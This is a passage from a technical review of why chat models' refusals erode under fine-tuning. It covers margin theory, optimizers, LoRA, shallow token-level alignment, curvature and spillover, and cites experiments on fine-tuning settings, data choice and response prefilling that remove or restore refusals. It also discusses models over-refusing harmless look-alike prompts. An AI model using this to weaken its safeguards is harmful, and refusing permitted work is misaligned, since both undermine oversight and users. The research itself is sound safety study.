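| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | squared coefficients, each divided by its pretrained size | 67% |

Every row has the same training data and the same fit to it. Only the starting weights differ, yet a harmful request in bland words would get most of the usual refusal score in one row and none in another.

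Anguita and colleagues also identify an intermediate regime that is both rich and dependent on pretraining, and they prove that these two properties trade off. If the penalty grows like the coefficient to the power a and falls like the pretrained coefficient to the power b, then b is at most a − 1. When a = 1, which gives the strongest preference for few features, the penalty cannot depend on pretraining.

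A test of the theory used an image classifier pretrained on 98 categories and fine-tuned on the remaining two, repeated for 50 random pairs. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as predicted, although the ranking of the individual settings was not always consistent. Language models also showed some dependence on pretraining in the branching experiment described earlier.

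The theory assumes that the network's output is reset to zero before fine-tuning, but chat models are fine-tuned without this reset. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) keep the pretrained output in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*. In the limit they study, where the two layers start nearly balanced, the penalty on a coefficient z is zero to leading order if it keeps its inherited sign, |z| if it is new, and 2|z| if it reverses its inherited sign.

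This can save a great deal of data. Without noise, the number of examples needed to find the right coefficients is roughly proportional to

s + f + m ln d

where s is the number of relevant coordinates, f the number of irrelevant ones that pretraining used, m the number of relevant ones that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and d the total. With 50 relevant coordinates out of a million, the formula gives about 740 from scratch. If pretraining correctly found 45 of them and used no irrelevant ones, it gives about 120. Something similar might explain why a few hundred refusals can change a chat model's behavior so much.

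With noisy data, the quality of the solution depends on when training stops. The network first refits the coefficients it inherited, keeping their signs fixed, and then abruptly adds missing coordinates one at a time. A coordinate enters only after it accumulates a certain amount of gradient, and one with the wrong sign needs twice as much as a missing one. Declèves and colleagues prove that, given enough examples and a strong enough signal, every relevant coordinate enters before any new irrelevant one. Stopping once the relevant coordinates have entered gives a better solution than training to the end, which fits the noise.

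But early stopping does not necessarily remove irrelevant coordinates that the network inherited from pretraining. If a pretrained model already associates alarming words with refusing, short safety training may leave that association in place, and we would not need a preference for wide margins to explain why it persists. This is an inference from regression with squared error, and nobody has tested it on refusal.

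### Fitting the labels without losing the starting point

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested whether a network that fits all its labels still depends on its initial weights. They trained image classifiers from random weights at 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a low learning rate and batches of 128, the test accuracy of a nine-layer network ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left this gap essentially unchanged.

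Adam-type methods behaved very differently. At the same learning rate and batch size, the spread was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon.

A network with only two weights shows why. If its output is abx, gradient descent with infinitely small steps changes a and b but never changes a² − b², so the initial imbalance between the layers survives. Finite SGD steps wear it away slowly, weight decay does so faster, and Adam's rescaling of each gradient disrupts it directly. (With cross-entropy, a and b grow forever, so a fixed imbalance eventually becomes negligible, but under gradient descent this takes as long as the growth of the margins.)

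Das and colleagues use this to define a measure of training time for each optimizer. For SGD, it is the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size. Training for 5,000 epochs at the low learning rate brought this measure to only about 0.012. A higher learning rate and smaller batches brought it to about 4.7 within 300 epochs, and the spread fell to 9.7 points. For Adam, the measure is the sum of the learning rates.

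A short AdamW run at a low learning rate should preserve much of its starting point, which supports the short-training view. The AdamW result seems to favor the margin theorist because it shows an optimizer mostly erasing the effect of the starting point, but those runs involved far more training. The Adam-type runs with batches of 128 took about 94,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.001, so the learning rates summed over all steps come to roughly 94, ignoring learning-rate decay. For a fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps at 0.00002, the sum is 0.06, about 1,500 times less. Even a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the pretrained weights by only 0.6% over that run.

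That comparison is rough because the experiments trained image classifiers on small photographs and varied the size of random initial weights, which is much simpler than the content of pretrained weights. A well-tuned SGD recipe also eliminated the spread while reaching 94.2% accuracy, so the outcome doesn't have to depend on the starting point, even with SGD.

### Each optimizer has its own margin

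The choice of optimizer also changes the limit. Gradient descent maximizes the margin relative to the ordinary length of the weight vector. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so all weights move by similar amounts. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that Adam maximizes the margin relative to the max-norm, the size of the largest weight. It also proves that spectral descent, an idealized version of Muon, maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm, the most that the weight matrix can stretch any vector. Both proofs are for linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy and a decaying learning rate.

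This difference could matter for shortcuts. Suppose a harmful prompt has alarming wording of size 10 and 10,000 incidental details of size 1 each. A weight of 0.1 on the wording gives a margin of 1, and so does a weight of 0.0001 on each of the details. Together, the weights on the details are a tenth as large as the weight on the wording by gradient descent's measure (0.01 against 0.1), but a thousandth as large by Adam's (0.0001 against 0.1). Puli and colleagues' claim that memorizing exceptions requires only small weights may therefore be stronger for Adam than for the gradient descent they analyzed.

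Adam also approaches its limit faster than gradient descent does. Fan and colleagues show that the shortfall in the margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/3) for Adam and t^(−1/2) for spectral descent, compared with 1/ln t for gradient descent. Normalized updates don't shrink when the gradient does, so margins can grow roughly in proportion to the total length of the steps. In the example with two prompts, raising both margins from 5 to 78 might then take something like ten times as much training instead of 10³¹ times.

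In practice, Adam could not sustain that pace, because its update includes a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to prevent division by zero. Once gradients are smaller than this constant, which happens at a margin of about 18 for features of length 1, updates shrink again and the weights drift towards gradient descent's solution. Fan and colleagues saw both phases in their experiments but concluded that the second requires unrealistically long training.

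For AdamW, then, the case for the short-training view depends on the margin at which developers stop training, rather than on gradient descent being slow. If they stop at a margin of 5, differences between the pretrained model's scores can still be larger than the margin.

Muon raises a similar issue. The standard implementation approximates the spectral update with five rounds of a polynomial formula, and adds a stabilizer of 10⁻⁷ to the size of the gradient before dividing by it. *From Spectral to Frobenius* proves that this version ends up maximizing gradient descent's margin, because the update becomes proportional to the gradient once the gradient is far smaller than the stabilizer. With the stabilizer set to zero and a fixed number of rounds, training may end up maximizing neither margin. Muon does maximize the spectral margin in the limit if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm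 of training time, although the standard polynomial also needs a stabilizer that shrinks with the gradient.

For features of length 1, the gradient reaches 10⁻⁷ at a margin of about 16, where the model would give the wrong response once in ten million tries. Fine-tuning normally stops well before that, while Muon still behaves more like its idealized version. The true limit of practical Muon is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in a short run.

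### Whether implicit bias applies to LoRA

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA adapters, and some researchers doubt that implicit-bias theory covers them. Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that a LoRA update must lie on a low-dimensional, curved set of matrices, so "the implicit bias arguments do not apply". If so, increasing the rank would increase overfitting, with no helpful bias to offset it.

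But the paper makes this claim in a discussion of related work and doesn't prove it. Its theorems concern the adapter that minimizes the training loss under a constraint on its size, not the path an optimizer takes. When Arunan J fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 500 examples of a sentiment task, accuracy did fall at high rank, from 90.0% at rank 32 to 64.8% at rank 128. However, the learning rate was the same at every rank and the adapter's output was not scaled down as rank increased, so a higher-rank adapter could change the model more at each step. These training settings could therefore explain the drop even if implicit bias is present.

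The regularized analysis by Xu and colleagues from the last section is a partial counterexample, because its best adapter can point in the max-margin direction for the new data. If the new data lack some of the original classes, this happens only over an intermediate range of penalties. With a weaker penalty, the adapter points in a different direction, which also lowers the scores of the missing classes. For perpendicular examples, the direction in the weak-penalty limit is still the max-margin solution if the missing classes are counted as competitors. The theorem requires at least two classes in the new data, so if we treat refusing and complying as the only classes, it doesn't cover benign fine-tuning data that contain no refusals.

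LoRA may also have its own measure of size. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) notes that penalizing the squared entries of both adapter matrices is equivalent to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product. This norm adds up how much the product stretches vectors along each of its main directions, so the penalty favors updates that use few directions. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) found a sign of this in GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA on a small Shakespeare dataset. Within 500 iterations, runs with more weight decay had a lower ratio of nuclear norm to ordinary matrix size, meaning their updates were concentrated in fewer directions.

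Implicit-bias arguments can apply to LoRA, but they don't necessarily predict the same margin as for full fine-tuning. It is less clear that a short run is long enough for them to matter. Xu and colleagues justify their penalty by comparing it to AdamW's weight decay, but with a decay of 0.01 and 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, weight decay shrinks the adapter by only about 0.6% in total. Such a run probably ends far from the balance between loss and penalty that the theorem describes.

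### The same data with different settings

The most direct evidence for the short-training view comes from experiments on refusal. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) took chat models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction data. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of gradient accumulation steps and number of epochs. They ran the main sweeps on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B, and further tests on Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-3B.

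| Model | Later training data | Unsafe responses, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe responses, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% |
| Phi-3-3B | Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% |

Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation generally led to fewer unsafe responses. Models trained with these settings might have learned less, so Kim and colleagues trained them for more epochs and compared how well the models followed instructions. On a ten-point scale, the best settings raised the instruction-following score from 4.46 to 4.89 after training on Dolly, but lowered it from 4.98 to 4.67 after training on Alpaca.

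If these runs had been close to the max-margin limit for the later data, the settings should hardly have mattered, because gradient descent approaches the same limit at any batch size and any small enough learning rate. But the rate of unsafe responses differed more than threefold between runs on the same data, which suggests that they stopped at quite different solutions, well short of any common limit.

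The evidence has some weaknesses. For the Llama models, a response counted as unsafe if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so harmless evasions would count as unsafe. The best of many settings will also tend to look somewhat better than it is. Part of the improvement may come from more refusal in general. On harmless prompts that resemble attempts to trick the model, the best settings lowered Llama's score from 80.48 to 74.76 and Qwen's from 88.57 to 80.00. The choice of data also mattered a great deal, since fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, produced no unsafe responses.

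### The margin theorist's reply

A margin theorist can accept all of this and drop only the assumption that training runs to its infinite limit. Sequential max-margin implies that refusal depends on how far the later training goes. In the earlier example of one refusal and one later answer, with a cosine of −0.6, the model still refuses 83% of the time if later training stops at half the margin that safety training reached, but only 7% of the time if it stops at twice that margin. Learning rates and batch sizes would then matter because they change how far the weights move.

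Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from their starting values gave more unsafe responses. LoRA, which restricts the update, also reduced unsafe responses on Dolly to 3.72%. But distance can't fully explain the unsafe responses, at least not in a simple way. A penalty on squared weights, one of the standard methods they tried against forgetting, lowered the rate only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and did not lower it on Alpaca. Almost any theory of forgetting would also predict a link between distance and lost refusals.

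The theorist can add that part of the mechanism starts early, since the hardest examples already dominate the gradient in an ordinary run. Reaching the exact max-margin direction may take extremely long, but a classifier can get close to it much sooner. In the two-point example that started from zero, the weights were within 5 degrees of that direction after 100 steps. But a chat model starts from pretrained weights, and in the example with pretrained margins of −2 and −10, the weights were still 20 degrees from the max-margin direction when training stopped.

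The margin explanation is also consistent with dependence on pretraining. If fine-tuning barely changes a network's features, those features define the space in which training widens the margins, so two pretrained models will have different max-margin solutions. Even the lazy solutions in the table of regimes depend on which features are large.

To tell the two views apart, researchers could compare runs that use different learning rates and batch sizes but start from the same model, use the same optimizer, and reach the same margins on the same training data. If learning rate and batch size affect refusal only through how far training goes, these runs should refuse nearly the same new prompts. If they don't, the path a short run takes matters in a way the margin explanation omits. Kim and colleagues matched their runs by how well the models followed instructions, but that doesn't settle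 the question because two models with similar scores can have very different margins.

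## The view that token order and loss curvature cause the failures

A chat model writes a refusal one token at a time, and its scores are not linear in its weights. The margin explanation mostly leaves out both facts because it models refusal as a single score from a linear classifier. Several research groups argue that one or the other of these facts is enough to make refusal fragile, even if gradient descent did not favor wide margins.

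### Refusals that depend on their opening words

The argument from token order comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their pretrained versions at each token position in harmful answers. They measured KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as their predictions differ. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, a pattern they called shallow alignment.

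These chat models nearly always begin refusals the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. A pretrained model can finish such a refusal without safety training. Pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". For pretrained Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

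Standard training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write refusals for SFT don't write ones that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal receives almost no penalty for what it would write after other openings, because it rarely produces them.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the first few tokens of a reply also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety. Given an ordinary request, a chat model assigns high probability to an opening such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Replies in task-specific datasets usually start with the answer instead, so their first few tokens produce large errors and large gradients, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries, the share of harmful requests it answered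 rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten steps, and reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

To test this, they changed the loss so that a token's gradient shrinks as its probability rises above its starting value. The gradient is multiplied by

2 / (1 + e^(β × rise in log-probability))

The constrained loss sets β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token's probability doubles, its gradient falls to 40% of its ordinary size at β = 2, but only to 97% at β = 0.1. After training on the summaries with this loss, Llama answered 3.2% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training, and the quality of its summaries was almost the same. When every token had the same β, a small value didn't protect refusal, and a large one stopped the model from learning the task. The constraint was less worthwhile on math problems, because it lowered accuracy from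 41.7% to 37.4% and ordinary training had done little damage to refusal there.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that starting a model's responses with a refusal phrase can restore refusals lost in fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra training on about 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. The fine-tuning raised the share of harmful benchmark requests it answered from 0% to 59.6%. Starting its responses with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut this to 2.1% without changing any weights. The same phrase was less effective in a version trained on only 256 extra refusals, where it cut the share from 85.7% to 34.9%.

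There is less evidence that shallowness is unavoidable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as much in total as standard DPO did. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A model's activations can also contain information about harm deep into a response, even if its output doesn't reflect this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn at later points in a response and read the model's activations there. A linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless responses more easily the later these tokens were inserted.

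### Why later tokens might receive little gradient

Qi and colleagues described where safety training acts. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a proof of why it acts there. They start from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a response in the way it began. Formally, they assume that after some position in each response in the safety data, the pretrained model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.

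A model learns little from a token it already predicts with high probability. In SFT, the gradient at each token depends on the error in the predicted probabilities, which for the target token is 1 minus its probability. If the first word of a refusal has probability 0.01 and a word near the end has probability 0.999, their errors are 0.99 and 0.001. The first update therefore acts mostly on the opening.

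Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient at each late token is at most

C √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

where C limits how quickly the model's scores can change with its weights. For ε = 0.001 this is 0.045 C. A direct calculation from the prediction error gives a much smaller limit, √2 ε C, or 0.0014 C, so for SFT the effect on a single token is stronger than the theorem states. In DPO, the first update combines the same kind of token gradients from the refusal and the harmful answer. The pretrained model is also confident about the later tokens of the harmful answer, so DPO at first does little to make them less likely.

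The proof then proceeds by induction. A small update leaves the late predictions almost as confident as before, so the next update also has little effect on them. If the step size is small enough, the late predictions stay within a distance δ of the pretrained model's throughout training. The condition on the step size keeps the total distance that the weights travel below

(√(ε + δ) − √ε) / α

where α depends on the smoothness of the model. With δ = 0.1 and α = 1, the weights may travel 0.29 if ε is 0.001, and 0.07 if ε is 0.5. Autoregressive consistency thus extends the guarantee about fourfold in this example, but late predictions in any smooth model would change little if its weights barely moved. The theorem also takes it for granted that training succeeds on the opening. It does not show that the weights can travel far enough to teach a refusal before the guarantee runs out.

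The assumption fits real models only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off near 0.5 rather than 1. They call this a soft version of consistency, since many different words could continue the same response. But at ε = 0.5, the bound on the late gradient is 2C, which is larger than any gradient the softmax can produce, so it doesn't constrain the gradient. The average error at a late token is still about half of its maximum. A refusal can also have hundreds of late tokens (one that Qi and colleagues quote has 325), and their gradients could together outweigh those of the opening tokens if they pointed in similar directions.

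The best defense of the theory is that most of these late errors concern wording. After "I cannot", a model may split its probability between "help" and "assist" while being almost certain to continue refusing. Training on such a token changes how the refusal is worded, not whether the model refuses. The relevant quantity would then be the total probability of continuing to refuse, which an average over exact tokens doesn't measure.

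Even so, token order explains where in a response safety training acts, not which prompts it covers. The proof treats all harmful prompts in the training data alike, so it can't explain why a model would refuse a plainly worded request but answer the same request in technical language. It does explain why the difference is so abrupt. If the first few tokens of the response determine whether the model refuses, a rewording only has to change those tokens to get an answer.

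### How a path can bend towards refusal

The curvature argument tries to explain why harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal. Refusal seems to depend on a small number of directions in weight space, so training on an unrelated task should miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If an update points in a random direction among n weights, about d/n of its squared length falls in d chosen directions. For 100 directions and 7 billion weights, that is about one part in 70 million. They argue that training starts out perpendicular to the directions that matter and then curves towards them.

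They measure alignment by the average log-probability of the desired responses to a set of safety prompts. They assume that before fine-tuning, the model reproduces the desired distribution of responses exactly. No change to the weights can then improve alignment, and a small change Δ lowers it by about

½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix for those prompts. The alignment-sensitive directions are the few in which F, and therefore the model's sensitivity, is largest. (An appendix replaces the exact match with a weaker assumption, that the loss of alignment is at least this large up to a cubic error.)

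Fine-tuning then follows the negative gradient of a new loss. After a short time t, with infinitely small steps, the weights have moved by

−t g + ½ t² H g + terms of order t³

where g is the gradient at the start and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the new loss. The first term is the initial direction, and the second describes how the path bends. Springer and colleagues define an "Alignment Instability Condition" with three parts. F must be concentrated in a few directions, g must have almost no component in them, and Hg must have a component in them of size at least γ, weighted by F.

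Two weights are enough to show the mechanism. Let x measure progress on math tutoring, let y be the alignment-sensitive direction, and let the fine-tuning loss be

−x − 0.2xy

Training starts at (0, 0), where the gradient has no y component. But once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the training loss. For small t, x is about t and y is about 0.1t². If the loss of alignment is 50y², it grows as 0.5t⁴, reaching 0.03 at t = 0.5, 0.5 at t = 1, and about 8 at t = 2. Someone who checked the first gradient, or even the first few steps, would see nothing wrong.

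The general theorem says that movement into the sensitive directions, weighted by F, is at least

½ γ t² − a t − terms of order t³

where a is the size of the gradient's initial component in those directions, also weighted by F. Squaring the first term gives the paper's main result, a quartic scaling law in which the loss of alignment grows at least in proportion to t⁴. Springer and colleagues offer this as the reason why refusal can seem stable and then collapse.

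The derivation has a gap because its formula for the loss of alignment is accurate only up to an error of order t³, which for small t can be larger than t⁴. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its alignment loss is exactly quadratic in y, but the general law needs an extra condition that removes the cubic error. Degradation also follows only where γ is large enough, though the paper describes it as inevitable. Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ in a language model, because the second derivatives required too much computation, and they didn't test whether the damage grows as t⁴.

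Their experiments test other parts of the theory. On 100 safe responses, the Fisher matrix was concentrated in a few directions in every type of layer. They then fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, and a judge model scored the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. The score before fine-tuning and the scores for four of the datasets show the range.

| Later training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
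|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Llama with LoRA was no more harmful after training on the summaries or the math problems than before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that damage is inevitable. To predict the harmfulness scores, Springer and colleagues put each finished update into the formula above, using the Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights, this overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the harmful answers than for the harmless datasets. It did not identify a subset of Alpaca that earlier researchers had selected for its tendency to weaken refusal, and it showed no clear relation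 to harmfulness with LoRA. Because the score uses only the finished update, it tests whether movement in sensitive directions damages safety but can't show that the training path curved toward those directions.

Bending can also happen in the margin explanation. Suppose a linear classifier starts with a margin of zero on two later examples, (2, 1) and (1, −1), with labels already multiplied in, and that the refusal margin depends only on the second weight. Under the exponential loss, the two examples' contributions to the first update add up to (3, 0), so the refusal margin doesn't change at first. But the margin of (2, 1) grows twice as fast, so its contribution shrinks sooner and the second weight begins to fall, changing by about −1.5t² after a short training time t. The total update eventually points along (2, −1), the max-margin direction for the later data. The first gradient can therefore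 be perpendicular to the refusal direction even though the max-margin solution is not.

The explanations make different predictions when each later example is individually perpendicular to the refusal direction. A linear classifier then never moves in that direction, but a network whose features change still can. The explanations also differ on the effect of movement. The curvature explanation assumes that the model starts at an optimum, so any movement in a sensitive direction does harm. In the margin explanation, refusal has no finite optimum, and later data that push in the right direction strengthen it.

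### Whether safety training leaves sharp directions

The curvature theory assumes that refusal in the safety-trained model is very sensitive to weight changes in some directions. The margin explanation suggests that refusals the model has learned well are much less sensitive. Guo and colleagues estimate F from squared gradients of the refusal's log-probability. In a model with only two options, those gradients are proportional to 1 minus the probability of refusing, so raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 divides the estimate by 100.

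They found a drop of about this size. After training on 10,000 refusals, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix, which measures sensitivity in the matrix's most sensitive direction, was about two orders of magnitude lower in most layers, so safety training had flattened the loss landscape. Before this extra training, the safety Fisher was more concentrated than the one for science questions, with about 49% of the measured total in the top direction of each block of weights, compared with 27%.

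Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples then raised the top eigenvalue in the last layer by a factor of 11.2. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same step raised it by a factor of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that returning sharpness in the last layers disrupts refusal. But the loss of refusal could equally have caused the sharpness, because they measured sharpness after refusal had already failed, and the gradients of refusals grow as refusals become less likely. This doesn't easily explain why sharpness continued to fall in the middle layers. If lower refusal margins were the only cause, we would expect gradients to grow there too, unless the middle layers had also become less important to the score.

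Their results on the choice of data are better evidence for the curvature theory. They ranked Alpaca examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful training data, and fine-tuned on the 100 least similar. The model trained on 256 extra refusals then answered 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Under a second ranking method the figure was 61.8%, and for the model trained on 10,000 refusals, that method's low-conflict data did slightly more damage than random data. Conflict in the first gradient therefore affects how much refusal erodes, but removing the worst of it doesn't prevent erosion. Curvature would explain this, but so would many weak conflicts adding up, since even the least similar examples in a dataset need not have gradients perpendicular to refusal.

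### Spillover without an exponential tail

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study a model fine-tuned with squared loss instead of exponential loss. Squared loss penalizes the squared difference between each output and a target number. The weights settle at finite values under this loss, so the max-margin theorem can't explain any of the model's behavior.

They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs. The result depends on the tangent space of the fine-tuning data, which is the set of directions in weight space formed by combining the gradients of the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. When updates are small, gradient descent moves the weights almost entirely within this space. The overlap γ is the smallest root-mean-square change that a unit step in any of these directions causes in the outputs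 on the other inputs.

With one fine-tuning example whose gradient has length 1, the argument takes a few lines. If its output has to rise by 1.8, the shortest update that achieves this moves the weights by 1.8 along that gradient. If γ is 0.3, the outputs on the other inputs change by 0.54 on average in the same sense. The only ways to reduce this are to leave the example partly unlearned or to choose a longer update that leaves the tangent space, and gradient descent does not look for one. The general theorem says that

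spillover ≥ constant × (γ × initial error / σ)²

where σ is the largest rate at which the fine-tuning outputs can change per unit of movement.

A nonlinear model's gradients change during training, but the proof shows that the part of the movement outside the original tangent space grows only as the square of the initial error, so it is small when that error is small. The theorem therefore covers short, gentle fine-tuning of a smooth model on few examples. Because γ is the smallest overlap over all directions in the tangent space, it usually shrinks as the dataset grows, which weakens the guarantee.

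For refusal, squared loss can give exactly the same result as sequential max-margin. In the earlier example of one refusal and one later answer with a cosine of −0.8, squared loss with a target of 1 also lowers the refusal margin from 1 to −0.44. Both give this result because they make the smallest change to the weights that fits the new example. This is also an implicit bias, but it doesn't require a loss with an exponential tail or weights that grow without bound.

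The two losses differ on examples that the model already gets right. If the later example started with a score of 3, sequential max-margin would not change the weights, but squared loss would pull the score back to 1, raising the refusal margin by 1.6. Longer training also keeps increasing the scores under cross-entropy, but has no effect under squared loss once the model has fitted the targets. Researchers could measure how much the exponential tail contributes by fine-tuning the same chat model separately with each loss until the later examples reach the same scores, then comparing refusals. If both losses eroded refusals equally, the tail would not be needed to explain the erosion.

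So far the evidence comes from toy models. Awasthi and colleagues trained a linear model and a small network with one attention layer on synthetic data from two populations, then fine-tuned them on relabeled examples from one population and measured changes on the other (spillover). Spillover rose with the number of directions the two populations shared. Penalizing distance from the starting weights made the weights move less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. They also report that spillover grew as the second population moved further away, and take this as evidence against the idea that only nearby inputs change. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they increased the distance by scaling up the inputs, and in a linear model an 80-fold increase in input variance alone raises spillover 80-fold.

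They say the theory still needs detailed testing on language models. It also bounds the size of the change but not its sign, so a large spillover could mean the model refuses more.

### Margins computed token by token

The conflict between token order and margins mostly disappears if every token has its own margin. For a token with probability p, let the margin be

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a token with probability p has margin m = log(p/(1 − p)), its prediction error 1 − p equals 1/(1 + e^m). This factor makes late tokens' gradients small in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, and it is also why gradient descent gives distant examples little weight. Before safety training begins, a late token with probability 0.999 has a margin of 6.9, while the first word of the refusal, with probability 0.01, has a margin of −4.6. Because pretraining has already placed the late tokens far from the boundary,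 the opening tokens influence safety training most, as the closest examples do in max-margin classification.

The two accounts make different predictions about long training. As the opening becomes more likely, its gradient shrinks, and that gradient no longer dominates once the opening is as probable as the later tokens. In the limit that Thrampoulidis derived for a linear decoder, the starting margins don't matter, and the geometry of the embeddings alone determines which contexts become support vectors. Under the margin account, shallow alignment should therefore result partly from stopping training early. The theorem of Lyu and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it limits how far the weights can move.

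Longer training on ordinary refusals would not directly teach the model to return to refusing after it has started to comply, because the SFT data contains no such contexts. A max-margin solution has to satisfy only the constraints its training data sets. Both accounts therefore suggest changing the data. Qi and colleagues did this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on responses that switch to a refusal partway through. The difference from the pretrained model then extended to later tokens, and refusal eroded less when they fine-tuned the model on harmless tasks.

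The way DPO computes its margin is a further reason for it to be shallow. It computes one margin for the whole pair of responses by adding up the changes at every token. With β = 0.1, a change of 30 in the log-odds gives a margin of 3. If the opening words supply all of that change, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the learning signal for every later token also falls about tenfold. This is an inference from the formula. It fits the result that a different DPO schedule reached deeper, since the depth would depend on how training distributes the margin as well as on how the model generates text.

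Guo and colleagues come closest to measuring a margin of this kind. After each layer, they subtracted the highest score among a set of compliant tokens from the highest score among a set of refusal tokens, at the first position of the response. Before the harmless fine-tuning, this difference became positive near the output. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that fine-tuning reversed the sign of the margin without erasing what the model had learned about refusing, which would also explain why ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%.

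They also copied the final layer's activations from the model before fine-tuning into the model after it, which restored 96.9% of the margin. They take this as evidence that the last layer causes the failure. But only a normalization step and the output matrix come after that layer, so copying its activations nearly reproduces the original scores no matter where in the model the change arose.

Researchers could separate the explanations by tracking such a margin at every position, on many prompts, throughout safety training. If token order is the main cause, the margin should keep growing mostly in the opening, even after the model is as certain of the opening as of the rest. If exponential weighting is the cause, low margins at later positions should start to grow as soon as the opening is as certain as the rest, and prompts that began with the lowest margins should dominate the gradient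 at every position.

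## Does refusal behave like a max-margin classifier?

Chen and colleagues measured refusal margins on look-alikes, harmless prompts that sound harmful, in three chat models that already refused too many of them. The margin averaged 0.187 in Gemma-7B-it, 0.215 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.159 in Llama-2-13B-Chat. After five epochs of SFT on their 500 examples, which included 100 look-alikes with helpful answers, the averages on new look-alikes were −0.086, −0.093 and −0.081, respectively.

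These margins are hard to translate into behavior. The gap between two complete replies can easily be tens of units, as in the earlier example of a stock refusal and one compliant answer. Values near 0.2 therefore suggest averages per token, although the paper's formula doesn't include that step. The sign of the margin is also a poor predictor of compliance. At an average margin of +0.187, Gemma complied with 62–86% of look-alikes on five benchmarks. SFT lowered that margin by 0.27, yet compliance on the two largest benchmarks fell from 62% to 58% and from 86% to 85%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the margin fell by a similar amount, 0.31, but compliance on the same two benchmarks rose from 26% to 66% and from 55% to 91%.

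Chen and colleagues also examined how training on harmful prompts affects look-alikes. The gradients of harmful examples pointed in similar directions, so ten directions captured 82–89% of the squared length of the average harmful gradient. They derived a condition under which a small step along that gradient must raise a look-alike's refusal margin. The condition held for 70–84% of look-alikes, with no downward trend over the five epochs. The predicted changes in margin correlated only moderately with the actual changes (0.24–0.37).

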